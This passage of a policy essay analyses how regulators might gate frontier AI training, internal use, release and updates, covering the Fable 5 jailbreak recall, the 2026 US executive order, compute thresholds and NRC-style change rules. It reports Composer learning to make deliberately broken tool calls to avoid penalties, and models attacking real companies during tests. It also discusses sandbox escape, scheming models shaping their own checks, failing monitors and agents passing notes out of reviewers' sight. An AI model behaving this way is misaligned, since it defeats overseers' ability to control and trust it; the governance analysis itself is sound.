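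Stix and colleagues propose a more formal process. A company would test a model for scheming before staff could use it, and would limit access to people who needed it. One internal team would supervise each deployment, and a separate board would oversee that team. Before internal use began, the company would share a "system card" with selected government agencies and agree with them on emergency plans in case its controls failed. These recommendations are addressed to companies, which would still decide whether to deploy. A regulator could require the same documents and add a waiting period or a veto.

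### Testing is already a kind of use

Anthropic's incidents show that a review before internal deployment is hard to time. They occurred in tests that the company regularly runs before release, so a review held after unlimited testing would have come too late to prevent them. But if the rules banned testing until after the review, the reviewer would have no test results to examine.

An AI regulator could borrow from low-power reactor tests by letting named staff test a new model on isolated machines, under conditions agreed before training. The developer would need a review before it connected the model to live company systems, gave it to a large number of staff or let it work on its successor. Whether an activity needed a review would depend on what had already been permitted, which would avoid arguments about whether it was a "test" or a "deployment".

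The isolated machines would still need checking. Anthropic now sets requirements for partners that run its unreleased models without cyber safeguards, and these might have prevented the original misconfiguration. But MacCarthy and Beier point out that every sandbox has weaknesses and that a capable enough model might escape from even the best one available. Even the low-power stage would need to limit how long such a model could run unattended.

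### Would a gate slow down safety work?

Safety researchers need access to the newest models, partly because these are the most likely to behave in new ways. Researchers also use models as assistants: Anthropic relied on Claude to read the 9.2 million transcripts that its first scan had flagged, which no human team could have done in a reasonable time. A long wait for permission could delay the discovery of a problem or the tool that would fix it.

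Stix and colleagues give a good reason not to exempt safety research from review, even though an exemption would be the simplest answer. A scheming model would be especially dangerous in that work because it could help design the checks on itself. A better rule would depend on what the model can affect. Researchers could study it on isolated machines from the first day, and it could read old transcripts without being able to change them. Letting it rewrite the monitoring system would require a review, even if the aim was to improve monitoring.

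Any review will still take some time. Companies find this delay hard to accept voluntarily because, as MacCarthy and Beier explain, each fears a permanent loss if it slows down and a rival does not. Making review a legal requirement would reduce this pressure between companies in the same country, though not between countries. The delay is also easier to justify when research is moving twice as fast, since each week of unreviewed use then matters more.

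### Seeing inside the company

A regulator can see a product launch, but it might not know that a company has started using a new model internally. *Certified Safe* raised this enforcement problem. The Australian government did not learn of the Medicare breach for three months, which suggests how long even a serious incident can stay hidden.

METR's work shows that outsiders can learn a great deal when a company gives them access. Anthropic gave METR access to internal models, training data on computation, staff interviews and forecasts. But the arrangement was voluntary, so Anthropic could redact what it liked and drop a check halfway through. METR acknowledged that it might lose future access if it criticised redactions. A government inspector with a legal right to the records would not have that worry, and could read the evidence without revealing it to competitors.

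Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed a weaker measure that Congress could adopt sooner. Its framework would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). The government would then at least know which models to ask about. Existing laws may also cover more than companies expect. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts from the United States and the EU, and found that in most cases "deploy" could cover more than a public or commercial release. A court might disagree, so a new law should explicitly mention internal use.

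A determined company could still hide a model, but not easily while thousands of employees were using it, so protecting whistleblowers would help to enforce this review. It would help less in the case a reviewer would most want to know about, where a company gives the model to a handful of researchers and lets agents do the rest of the work.

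## What can a review before public release show?

A review before public release comes too late to prevent theft during training or harm from internal use. It can still prevent harm that outsiders would do with the model, and failures that appear only when many people use it.

### Risks that come with outside users

The risk that a model will help someone make a biological weapon comes mostly from public access. A company knows who its employees are, but a public chatbot may have hundreds of millions of users, and the danger requires only one who wants to start an epidemic but lacks the skill. Reviewers can estimate how much a model would help such a person by giving two groups of novices a harmless laboratory task similar in difficulty to making a weapon. One group uses the model and the other has only the internet. If the group with the model does much better, the developer has to show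 that its safeguards would withhold that help. The result is a rough guide, since growing a harmless microbe is not the same as making a weapon.

Cyberattacks by customers are harder to screen out, because a programmer checking her company's software for flaws and a thief looking for a way into it may type identical requests. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), its Mythos 5 model can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Defenders could use that skill too, so a reviewer has to ask how much the safeguards limit defensive work.

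Other failures are too rare to show up in ordinary tests. If a reviewer runs 30,000 test conversations and sees no serious failure, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 10,000 (at 95% confidence). At that rate, a product that handles 100 million conversations a day would produce 10,000 serious failures a day. Testers can find more failures by searching for them, but this doesn't show how often those failures would occur in normal use.

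### What the reviewer can test

A review before public release can examine the finished safeguards, which are the main evidence that earlier reviews lack. For example, Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, is the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with much stronger safeguards. An older model, Opus 4.8, answers certain questions about cybersecurity and biology in place of Fable 5, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

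Anthropic trained Fable to decline dangerous requests and added classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each conversation and can block a reply. Classifiers make mistakes, so the company set them to block many requests that were probably harmless. A user who gets slightly past them should then reach only harmless material. Legitimate users get refusals as a result, and many complained. A reviewer can measure how many harmful requests get through and how many harmless ones are blocked.

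Outside red-teamers look for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that bypass its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one kind of behaviour, while a universal one unlocks a whole class. Before Fable's launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). None found a universal jailbreak, though Anthropic expects somebody eventually will. The public can soon spend more hours trying than any review did, since 100,000 users spending three minutes each add up to 5,000 hours.

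A developer therefore can't honestly promise that nobody will break its safeguards, but it can explain how quickly it would notice a successful attack, how fast it could respond and how much damage the attacker could do in the meantime. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. A reviewer could test these arrangements by using a new jailbreak without warning and timing the company's response.

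Records of internal use are also most complete at this stage. They show how often the model exceeded its instructions in real work, which is valuable because models can sometimes recognise tests. They provide much less evidence about misuse, since few employees try to misuse the model, for example by seeking weapons instructions.

### Starting with chosen partners

A developer can learn more by first giving the model to a small group of organisations, which adds a checkpoint before public release. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026 with a warning about the model's hacking skills. It began with about 50 organisations and later expanded the group to about 200. These partners could use the model to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had anything similar.

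Use by the first 50 organisations could show whether the model damages systems during normal security work, and whether people can repair flaws as fast as the model finds them. A regulator could make expansion to 200 organisations depend on those results. But a clean record would be weak evidence that the safeguards can resist criminals, because vetted partners have little reason to attack them. Expansion would also give thieves more accounts to steal.

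In June, Anthropic offered two versions of one model. Trusted partners in its Project Glasswing programme got Mythos 5 for defensive work, and the public got Fable 5. A reviewer could use the same capability tests for both but would need a separate argument for each, based on who the partners are for Mythos 5 and on the classifiers for Fable 5.

### Weights that anyone can download

A company that runs a model on its own servers can add a classifier, ban an account or switch the model off. It can't do any of this once people have downloaded the weights. Classifiers are separate programs that a user can leave out, and further training can remove a model's tendency to refuse.

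A safety case for releasing weights therefore can't rely on safeguards or monitoring. The developer would have to show that the model is too weak to cause severe harm even after a skilled person has removed its refusals and trained it on dangerous material. The reviewer should test that altered version and leave a generous margin for the better tools and methods users will find in later years.

The developer might argue instead that the model adds little to what people can already do with other models. This can be true of each release even as the total risk grows, because each developer compares its model with those already released. Comparing every model with what a novice could do without AI would avoid this problem.

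Researchers can study downloadable weights closely, and customers who have them don't have to worry that a company or government will cut off their access. A developer could get some of the evidence it needs by offering the model through a paid interface for several months, then publishing the weights only if nothing serious had gone wrong.

### An executive order that ruled out licensing

The fullest test so far of a release gate for dangerous capabilities took place in the United States in 2026. In May the White House prepared an executive order under which developers could give the government access to powerful models for up to 90 days before trusted partners got them. President Trump cancelled the signing, saying he did not want a "blocker" in the way of the American lead over China (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the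 former White House AI adviser David Sacks had lobbied against the draft overnight.

The draft text that Lennett quotes made the 90-day review voluntary and ruled out licensing, as the final order does. Some reports, including The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*, described the review as mandatory.

On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It told agencies to create, within 60 days, a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days and work with it to select the trusted partners.

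The law firm Latham & Watkins points out in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) that the 30 days are counted back from when the partners get the model, not from public release. The government could therefore see a model earlier than many news reports implied. The order does not define a trusted partner. Its test covers only hacking, so a model whose only danger was its knowledge of biology would not qualify.

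Thirty days could be enough to review one type of risk, since a full-time team of six could have finished the outside review of Google's Gemini safety case in about 13 working days. But the testers would have to be ready when the model arrived. Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, expects any check before release to be rushed, because companies have a commercial interest in launching quickly. In Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, she suggests regularly assessing each company's most capable models instead.

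Section 3(c) of the order says that nothing in that section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. But the order leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact, and the Commerce Department used one of them within two weeks.

### The recall of Fable 5

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to chosen partners |
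| 12 June | The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone |
| 26 June | The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returned |
| 8 July | Axios reported that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch |

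The department used export controls, which normally limit what companies can send abroad. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known US use of the controls in this way. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it had to shut out Americans too. Axios' sources said the company had 90 minutes to take the models down.

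The government had acted on a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards. Amazon took its concerns to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who already knew about Mythos because large banks planned to use it. The letter to Anthropic gave no details of the security concern, and the company said it had received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

According to Anthropic, the researchers had prompted Fable to identify several software flaws, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tested, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

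Most of the public detail comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in playing down the danger. The government has not published its reasons and may have known more. But if Anthropic's comparison is right, withdrawing Fable did little to hinder attackers, who could have used one of the other models instead.

Anthropic and the government settled the dispute with a new classifier that Anthropic trained. It blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests. If one attempt in 100 still got through, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Anthropic says that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker, and that government testers at CAISI considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos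 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the Commerce Department lifted the controls after reviewing the national security concerns.

The US government helped test Fable before its launch but forced the model offline three days after the launch. A later discovery can be a good reason to reverse a decision, but nobody had agreed in advance how serious the discovery had to be.

Anthropic has since proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks, drafted with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it unlocks, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two. It might score higher on ease of use, because it seems to have involved little more than asking the model to read some code and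 fix the flaws. A regulator could use a scale like this, but shouldn't let the companies it regulates decide what score justifies a recall.

### OpenAI's delayed launch and the August framework

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone, but two weeks after the action against Anthropic, it agreed to start with a small group of partners and gave their names to the government. Stratfor reports that OpenAI did not think this kind of process should become the long-term default. Hale (2026) reports in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that the White House was also pressing Meta to join its voluntary reviews.

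At the start of August, the administration finished the framework required by the June order. A White House official confirmed this but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. It had not published the framework by 13 October, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*.

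In September it emerged that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. An official said this would give the United States time to secure its own systems first, and that the policy applied to every new frontier model. Anthropic did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

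Although protecting American systems first is a reasonable aim when a model is unusually good at hacking, making the British institute wait meant losing useful evidence. The institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards, and its tests of Mythos 5 had revealed serious misbehaviour. By 11 October the administration had dropped the request, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Two days earlier, the president's new AI task force had said developers must report security incidents involving their models.

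### Is this a licensing system?

Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls these arrangements de facto licensing. He argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. By using export controls against Anthropic, he says, the administration warned other companies what might happen to them, so the framework is "voluntary" in name only.

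Some on the right agree. On 26 June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) said the order in practice established an involuntary licensing or preapproval regime.

OpenAI's experience best supports Conner's view. The company wanted to launch, but the government asked it to wait, and it launched broadly after the government approved. Even if OpenAI was legally free to refuse, it had reason to comply because it had just seen a competitor lose its newest product in an evening.

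The Anthropic case is a weaker fit for Conner's description of an administration that punishes companies for not complying with its requests. Anthropic says that it had worked with the government for weeks and let it test Fable before the launch. According to the public record, the recall was prompted by a jailbreak, not by a refusal to undergo review. Conner also sees the recall as a stark contradiction of the June order, but legally it is not necessarily one, because Section 3(c) limits only what that section authorises, and the Commerce Department relied on separate powers.

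The government effectively had a veto over these releases in June and July. Licensing is usually more orderly, with an application, a known standard and a decision the company can appeal. A licence also gives a company some assurance that it can keep selling its product, which these companies lacked even though they faced the delays of a licensing system.

Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He worries mainly about how a president could use the power. The government could give early access to one political party and not the other, or delay a company's model while approving a rival's. There is no evidence that it has done either. The James Madison Institute, which promotes free markets, also warns that a government able to block a company's revenue can extract concessions, including limits on speech.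 Conner wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on dangerous models, but with public disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the president.

### Does review protect the biggest companies?

Large developers can handle a demanding review more easily than small ones. In the month before Fable's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards. It has since promised the government dedicated staff and a significant amount of computing power for testing and research. A start-up could not commit resources on that scale.

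A capability threshold answers part of this objection, because a company whose model has no advanced hacking skills wouldn't need a review. The government could also pay for the tests. But small developers who modify a powerful model with downloadable weights could cross the threshold without having the money or staff for a long review. They would need a cheaper process that reused the tests of the original model.

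The White House made the problem worse by discussing its framework only with selected companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that smaller and open-source developers were largely left out. More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Publishing it would take almost no effort and would remove the advantage those companies get from its secrecy, without weakening the review.

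The choice of trusted partners can distort competition in other industries too. A bank with early access to a model like Mythos can repair its systems before its competitors can. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes publishing the criteria for early access and basing them on what an organisation does, so that others can see why it qualifies.

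In June, though, the two companies that lost sales were among the largest in the industry. Amazon's role raises a different concern about competition because it makes its own AI models. It also sells access to Anthropic's models, so it stood to lose from the shutdown, and there is no sign that it acted in bad faith. But a regulator that will act on a competitor's report within hours needs a way to check the evidence first.

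### Does review help China?

AI companies objected that testing under the May draft would slow them down while Chinese developers faced no equivalent rule. Stratfor similarly argues that the June restrictions could help Chinese companies develop competing models and sell them abroad.

The delays in June and July were short. Fable was unavailable for about 18 days, and GPT-5.6 had a limited release for 12. A wait before release doesn't normally stop a company from using the model in its own research, so it delays income more than it delays progress. The action against Anthropic was an exception. The order was meant to protect an American advantage, but it barred the company's foreign employees from its best models, which could have slowed American research.

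The argument about foreign sales is stronger. A business in Paris that had started to rely on Fable lost it on a Friday night because of a decision in Washington, and might reasonably look for a supplier that Washington couldn't block. A fixed wait before launch would do less damage, since customers wouldn't yet depend on the model. The worry about China is therefore a better argument against sudden recalls than against a short review with a known end date, though the argument against reviews would be stronger if they regularly took months.

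### What secrecy costs

There are good reasons to keep parts of a review secret. Developers could train their models to pass published tests. A detailed list of the hacking skills that worry the NSA might also reveal to an enemy where American systems are weak.

These reasons apply to the test questions and perhaps to the exact pass marks, but they don't explain why the public can't know which kinds of model need a review, how long a review may take, who decides and how a company can challenge the decision. China publishes the pass marks for its own release test and still keeps control of the decision. The NRC withholds some security information about nuclear plants but publishes the findings it must make before a plant can run.

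A developer can't write a proper safety case without a known standard, because it can't tell what level of risk it has to stay below. It can ask the government whether a model is covered, but the answer may come after the developer has made important decisions, such as what training data to remove. A cautious company might weaken a useful model more than necessary, while another might gamble that officials won't object.

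Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether the government treats companies equally. If Fable had to go offline because it could find certain flaws, the same rule would seem to apply to GPT-5.5, which could find them too. There may be a good reason to treat the two models differently, such as a worry about what else the jailbreak could unlock in a stronger model, and officials would have had to give that reason if the criteria had been published.

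Mistakes are also harder to catch. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. It suggests using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and staff who can handle classified work, and they don't depend on AI developers for money. Agencies would still make the final decision, but an outside assessor would have examined the evidence, even if the public could not.

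## Do fixed gates suit models that keep changing?

The reviewers who attacked Fable 5 before its launch tested one model with one set of safeguards. Three weeks later, Anthropic was running it with a new classifier. Many AI products change faster than that, and critics of fixed gates object that development no longer happens in distinct stages. A company trains several versions at once, gives early ones to its staff and keeps updating the ones it has released. It can also make a model more capable by adding tools or giving it more computing time for each task. A regulator therefore first has to decide which version to review.

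### A new version every five hours

The coding tool Cursor is an extreme case. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company records customers' responses to its Composer model's work, turns them into rewards, adjusts the model's weights and runs a set of tests. If the tests show no significant decline, customers get the new version. The cycle takes about five hours, so at full speed the company could release roughly 870 versions in six months.

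The measured gains were small; for example, the model's edits stayed in customers' code about 2% more often. But live training also taught the model unintended tricks. Cursor at first threw out training examples in which the model had called a tool incorrectly, so when the model was likely to fail a task, it learned to avoid the penalty by making a broken call. It also learned to ask customers questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward.

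A review before release cannot observe habits that a model picks up from its users afterwards. Jackson and colleagues argue that live use also makes cheating harder to get away with, since customers want the work done. That is true of faults customers can see, but they would be much slower to notice a model that had learned to leave security holes in code that otherwise ran well.

### What compute thresholds miss

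Compute thresholds, which decide which models have to stop at a gate, also work badly for this kind of development. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of OpenAI's o3-mini, which matched the larger o1 model in mathematics and coding a few months after o1 came out. Training o3-mini probably took less than 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047.

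Both are reasoning models, which do better when they have more computation to work through a question. The philosopher Toby Ord warns in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that extra computation during use could make a model below the threshold as powerful as models above it. Regulators could add a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, for models whose later training lets them benefit from long reasoning. This would catch more of the capable models, but probably many weak ones too.

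Thresholds also catch models that hardly matter. If a base model took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train and the rule counts that computation towards its descendants, every version made from it exceeds a 10^26 threshold, including one that an engineer has briefly retrained to format dates correctly. Ordinary models also exceed the threshold as computation gets cheaper. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. It counted a base model and everything trained from it as one, so a law that counted each version would cover far more.

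The argument is now part of the debate in Congress. On 30 November 2026 David Sacks criticised a proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP, about a hundredth of what leading models use. He said it could impose costs on smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). A revenue or spending test like the one in Anthropic's June framework would exempt most smaller developers, but it wouldn't show which of a large company's many model versions deserve a review.

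Even counting the computation is getting harder. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count a failed run that it restarts from a checkpoint. They also ask whether it should count all the computation that customers use if models start learning continuously. A model above the threshold might also design a more efficient successor that falls below it. Legislators could settle these questions, but states might settle them differently. A threshold based on dangerous abilities would avoid the counting problem, but it would give developers a reason not to look for those abilities.

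### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that the law should apply to large AI developers and cover their risky activities as a whole. Some risks don't come from any single model. For example, a company might let a rival country steal a valuable training method, fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems, or quietly abolish the committee responsible for preventing both.

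Models can also be more dangerous together than separately. Suppose a company has a highly capable agent with no secret information about biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has such information. A reviewer might reasonably approve each one without considering what happens if the agent can query the weaker model.

They compare AI companies to banks. A drug rarely becomes riskier after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve it as a product, but a bank's failures can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight. Large AI developers are also easier to identify than dangerous models, because companies change more slowly. Their sample legal text would cover anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year developing advanced general-purpose AI.

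Such a company might have to report at regular intervals on new abilities and dangerous tendencies in any model it was training, storing or using. It might also have to disclose major decisions between reports, whether it described them as a new model, an update or a new training method. The law would then not need to define a "new model". It would still need to define which decisions are major, and a company in a hurry would be inclined to call its decisions minor.

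A company might try to escape the law by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and bank regulators already have ways of treating linked firms as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that the trick would be obvious. They have no good answer to the problem that dangerous abilities may spread to models made by companies too small for the law to cover.

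A California bill introduced in December 2026 applies the idea more forcefully. It would limit how much of their computing power the five fastest-moving developers can use for AI that improves itself, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). The companies would have to get monthly safety reports independently verified, and a state office would adjust the limits every quarter. Reviewing a single model could not control how a company divides its computing power between projects.

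### A check every quarter

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, also proposes organizing reviews by company, with regular assessments of each company's most capable models. She suggested to Axios in June 2026 that these could happen every quarter.

A quarterly review would cover models that a company never intends to release. Reviewers could repeat the same tests each quarter to detect gradual trends, and could examine how the company's models and safeguards work together. Because the review would not hold up a product launch, the company would have less reason to rush the reviewers.

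For the same reason, nobody would have to make a decision before an irreversible step. A risky change made at a random time would wait six or seven weeks on average for the next quarterly review, and up to thirteen. By then the company could have published the weights or used the model to train its successor. Regulating the company leaves the same gap if the company only has to report.

But Ball and Ramakrishnan say their approach is compatible with stricter duties, including independent audits before high-stakes decisions and even oversight as intensive as a nuclear plant's. Which companies the law covers is a separate question from when those companies must pause for review, so a legislature could regulate the company and still require gates before its most dangerous decisions.

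### Gates for changes

Regulators could require approval when a model's capability rises past a set level, when it gets new permissions, or when more people get access to it, rather than tying each gate to a named model. A company would then need approval to let an agent edit training code, even if the agent's weights hadn't changed, but not to use a slightly better version that did the same job under the same restrictions.

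The approval could also cover a range of versions. A regulator might allow any version of a model that scores below 30% on a test of hacking skill, has no internet access and works for no more than eight hours unattended. The developer could update the model daily within those limits.

Europe's Code of Practice and Google's internal policy already require a new assessment when a change undermines the reasons for accepting a model's risks. This is sensible, but it leaves the developer to decide which changes meet that test. Nuclear regulators have a more precise rule.

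### How a nuclear plant changes its equipment

Nuclear plant operators replace equipment and revise procedures for decades after a plant opens. Under section 50.59 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Changes, tests, and experiments*, they need the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's approval before making a change that would alter the technical specifications in their licence or meet any of eight criteria. They can make other changes without prior approval.

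The left column of the table paraphrases the eight tests. The right column illustrates how a regulator might adapt them to an AI update and does not describe an existing rule.

| A plant needs prior approval if the change would… | An AI developer would need prior approval if the update would… |
|---|---|
| More than minimally increase the frequency of an accident already in the safety report | More than minimally increase how often the model does something harmful that is already in the safety case, such as leaving its sandbox |
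| More than minimally increase the chance that important equipment malfunctions | More than minimally increase the chance that a safeguard fails, such as a monitor missing an attack |
| More than minimally increase the consequences of such an accident | More than minimally increase the damage such an action could do, for example by connecting the model to more systems |
| More than minimally increase the consequences of an equipment malfunction | More than minimally increase the damage if a safeguard fails, for example by removing a backup monitor |
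| Make a different type of accident possible | Open a new route to severe harm, such as the model's first access to the internet |
| Make it possible for important equipment to malfunction with a different result | Let a safeguard fail with a different result, such as a monitor that lets actions through when it crashes instead of stopping them |
| Exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material | Exceed or alter a fixed limit in the approval, such as a maximum score on a hacking test |
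| Depart from the safety report's method of evaluation | Replace the tests, graders or monitors behind the safety case with less strict ones |

The section also covers tests and experiments that use equipment outside the limits in the safety report. In AI, that would include a hacking exercise with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models attacked real companies during tests of this kind.

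The operator applies the tests itself. It must record why each change did not need approval and send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months. An AI regulator would need those summaries far more often, perhaps monthly, and would have to inspect some of the evaluations, because a developer that wants to ship an update has an incentive to find that it doesn't need permission.

### What counts as minimal?

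The present tests date from 1999. Before that, operators could generally make a change unless it affected the technical specifications or raised an "unreviewed safety question" (Federal Register, 1999). The newer wording is more detailed but gives no number for a "minimal" increase. In July 2026 the NRC proposed letting operators use calculated risks, such as the yearly frequency of damage to the reactor core, to show that an increase is minimal. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* would allow this only if the NRC had already accepted the operator's risk model for another use and the plant kept its safety margins and backup protections.

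AI developers have no risk models of that quality. A regulator could define a minimal increase as, say, less than five percentage points on a particular test, but it would choose that number largely by judgement.

Small increases can also add up. Under section 50.59, an operator compares a change with the current safety report, which includes revisions from earlier changes that didn't need approval, so the baseline moves. Fixed limits on the plant's barriers provide some protection, but under a similar rule, an AI model that changes every week could drift a long way in small steps. An AI rule should require developers to compare each version with the last one that an outside reviewer examined.

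The NRC also wants to let operators adopt some new methods of analysis without its prior approval, provided it has approved the process they use to check them. It expects this to help developers of new reactors in particular, because they will gather better data once the reactors are running. AI regulators would also need to allow for new methods, since models soon become too capable for existing tests. But approving a developer's process for choosing tests would make it easier for the developer to drop an inconvenient one. The regulator could guard against this by requiring the developer to run the old and new tests side by side for several months.

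### Safety cases that change with the model

A change rule works only if the developer has an up-to-date safety case to compare each change with. In 2024, Buhl and colleagues left open when and how developers should update their safety cases after deployment. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) have since proposed a template whose main claim is that a system "remains acceptably safe after update U". To support this claim, the developer shows that it followed a formal procedure for the change, that the new version does no significantly worse than the old one on safety tests, that continuous safety measurements are within preset limits, and that someone has approved the updated case.

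A small test will rarely find a statistically significant difference between the new version and the old one, so a developer could pass the comparison more easily by testing less. The limits set beforehand are better protection, as long as the developer can't change them.

Other work focuses on detecting when a safety case no longer holds. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) discusses monitors that detect when an autonomous system departs from its designers' assumptions. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes "continuous recertification", in which monitoring triggers a new safety evaluation when conditions change. One of its examples is a car system whose safety case relies partly on a monitor that detects inputs unlike the system's training data.

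For a frontier model, the safety case might assume that a person reads every change the model makes to training code. If the logs showed AI agents approving one another's changes, the permission based on that assumption could lapse until someone had reviewed it. The developer would have to state such assumptions clearly enough for a monitor to check them.

*Accountable partial understanding* (2026) points out that traditional safety cases are designed for a fairly stable system and body of evidence, with people in charge of the changes. AI developers can't count on any of these conditions. AI tools may select or summarise the evidence. Even a safety case that is refreshed every night cannot stop an update unless the law or the company requires a failed claim to block deployment.

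### Six months of weekly updates

Suppose a lab starts the year with a model that outside reviewers have approved for internal use. The model scores 20% on a hacking test with 200 tasks, and the approval allows up to 30%. The lab then updates it every week for 26 weeks, and each update adds one percentage point. Three other things happen:

- In week 6, the lab wants the model to edit training code.
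- In week 15, copies of the model start leaving notes for each other on a shared server, and nobody thinks of this as a change.
- In week 18, the lab lets the model compute ten times longer on each task, which adds another ten points without any training.

By week 26 the model scores 56%. The table shows how each approach would treat these events.

| Event | Gate for each new model | Change rule | Quarterly review |
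|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly updates | 26 reviews if every version is a new model, or none if only a new pretraining run counts | The lab assesses each one and needs approval in week 11, when the score passes 30% | Reviewers see the total gain in weeks 13 and 26 |
| Permission to edit training code | No review, because the model isn't new | Approval in week 6, before the lab grants the permission | Reviewers find it in week 13, seven weeks late |
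| Notes on a shared server | No review | Probably missed | Reviewers may find it in the logs in week 26, eleven weeks late |
| Longer computation | No review, because there is no training | Approval in week 18, before the lab makes the change | Reviewers find it in week 26, eight weeks late |

The per-model gate works badly under either definition. The outside review of Google's Gemini safety case took about 78 working days. Under the broader definition, 26 reviews of that size would take about 2,000 working days, or nine people working for a year, to cover one type of risk in one model. If only new pretraining runs count, no review takes place even though the model nearly triples its hacking score and starts editing training code.

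The change rule requires three outside decisions. In week 11, the reviewers might raise the limit to 45% in return for better monitoring. The longer computation would then raise the score to 48% in week 18, above the new limit. The lab can keep using its current version while it waits for each decision.

These results depend on the baseline. A one-point gain is two extra tasks out of 200, and a test of that size could not reliably distinguish two versions unless their scores differed by roughly eight points. If the lab had no fixed limit and compared each version only with the previous week's, it could honestly report 25 times that nothing significant had changed, and the only noticeable difference would be the longer computation.

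The quarterly review comes late in every case, but it has the best chance of finding the shared server. The change rule depends on an engineer recognising that something has changed, and OpenAI's staff missed such a change when their agents used a server in much the same way. Reviewers who read the logs every quarter could find what the lab had failed to report and check whether its 26 written assessments were honest.

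## Which gate catches which risk?

Reviewers have better evidence at each later gate, but some kinds of harm begin while they wait. For each harm, the table lists the last gate before it can start and the best evidence a reviewer could have at that gate.

| Risk | Last gate before harm can begin | Best evidence at that gate |
|---|---|---|
| Weight theft | Before training | Inspections of the data centre and a mock theft |
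| Training-time harm | Before training | Checks of sandboxes and graders, and the previous model's record |
| Internal sabotage | Before internal use | Tests of the model with the tools staff will give it, and attacks on the monitoring |
| Runaway research acceleration | Before internal use | Tests of AI research skill, and records of how much earlier models sped up the work |
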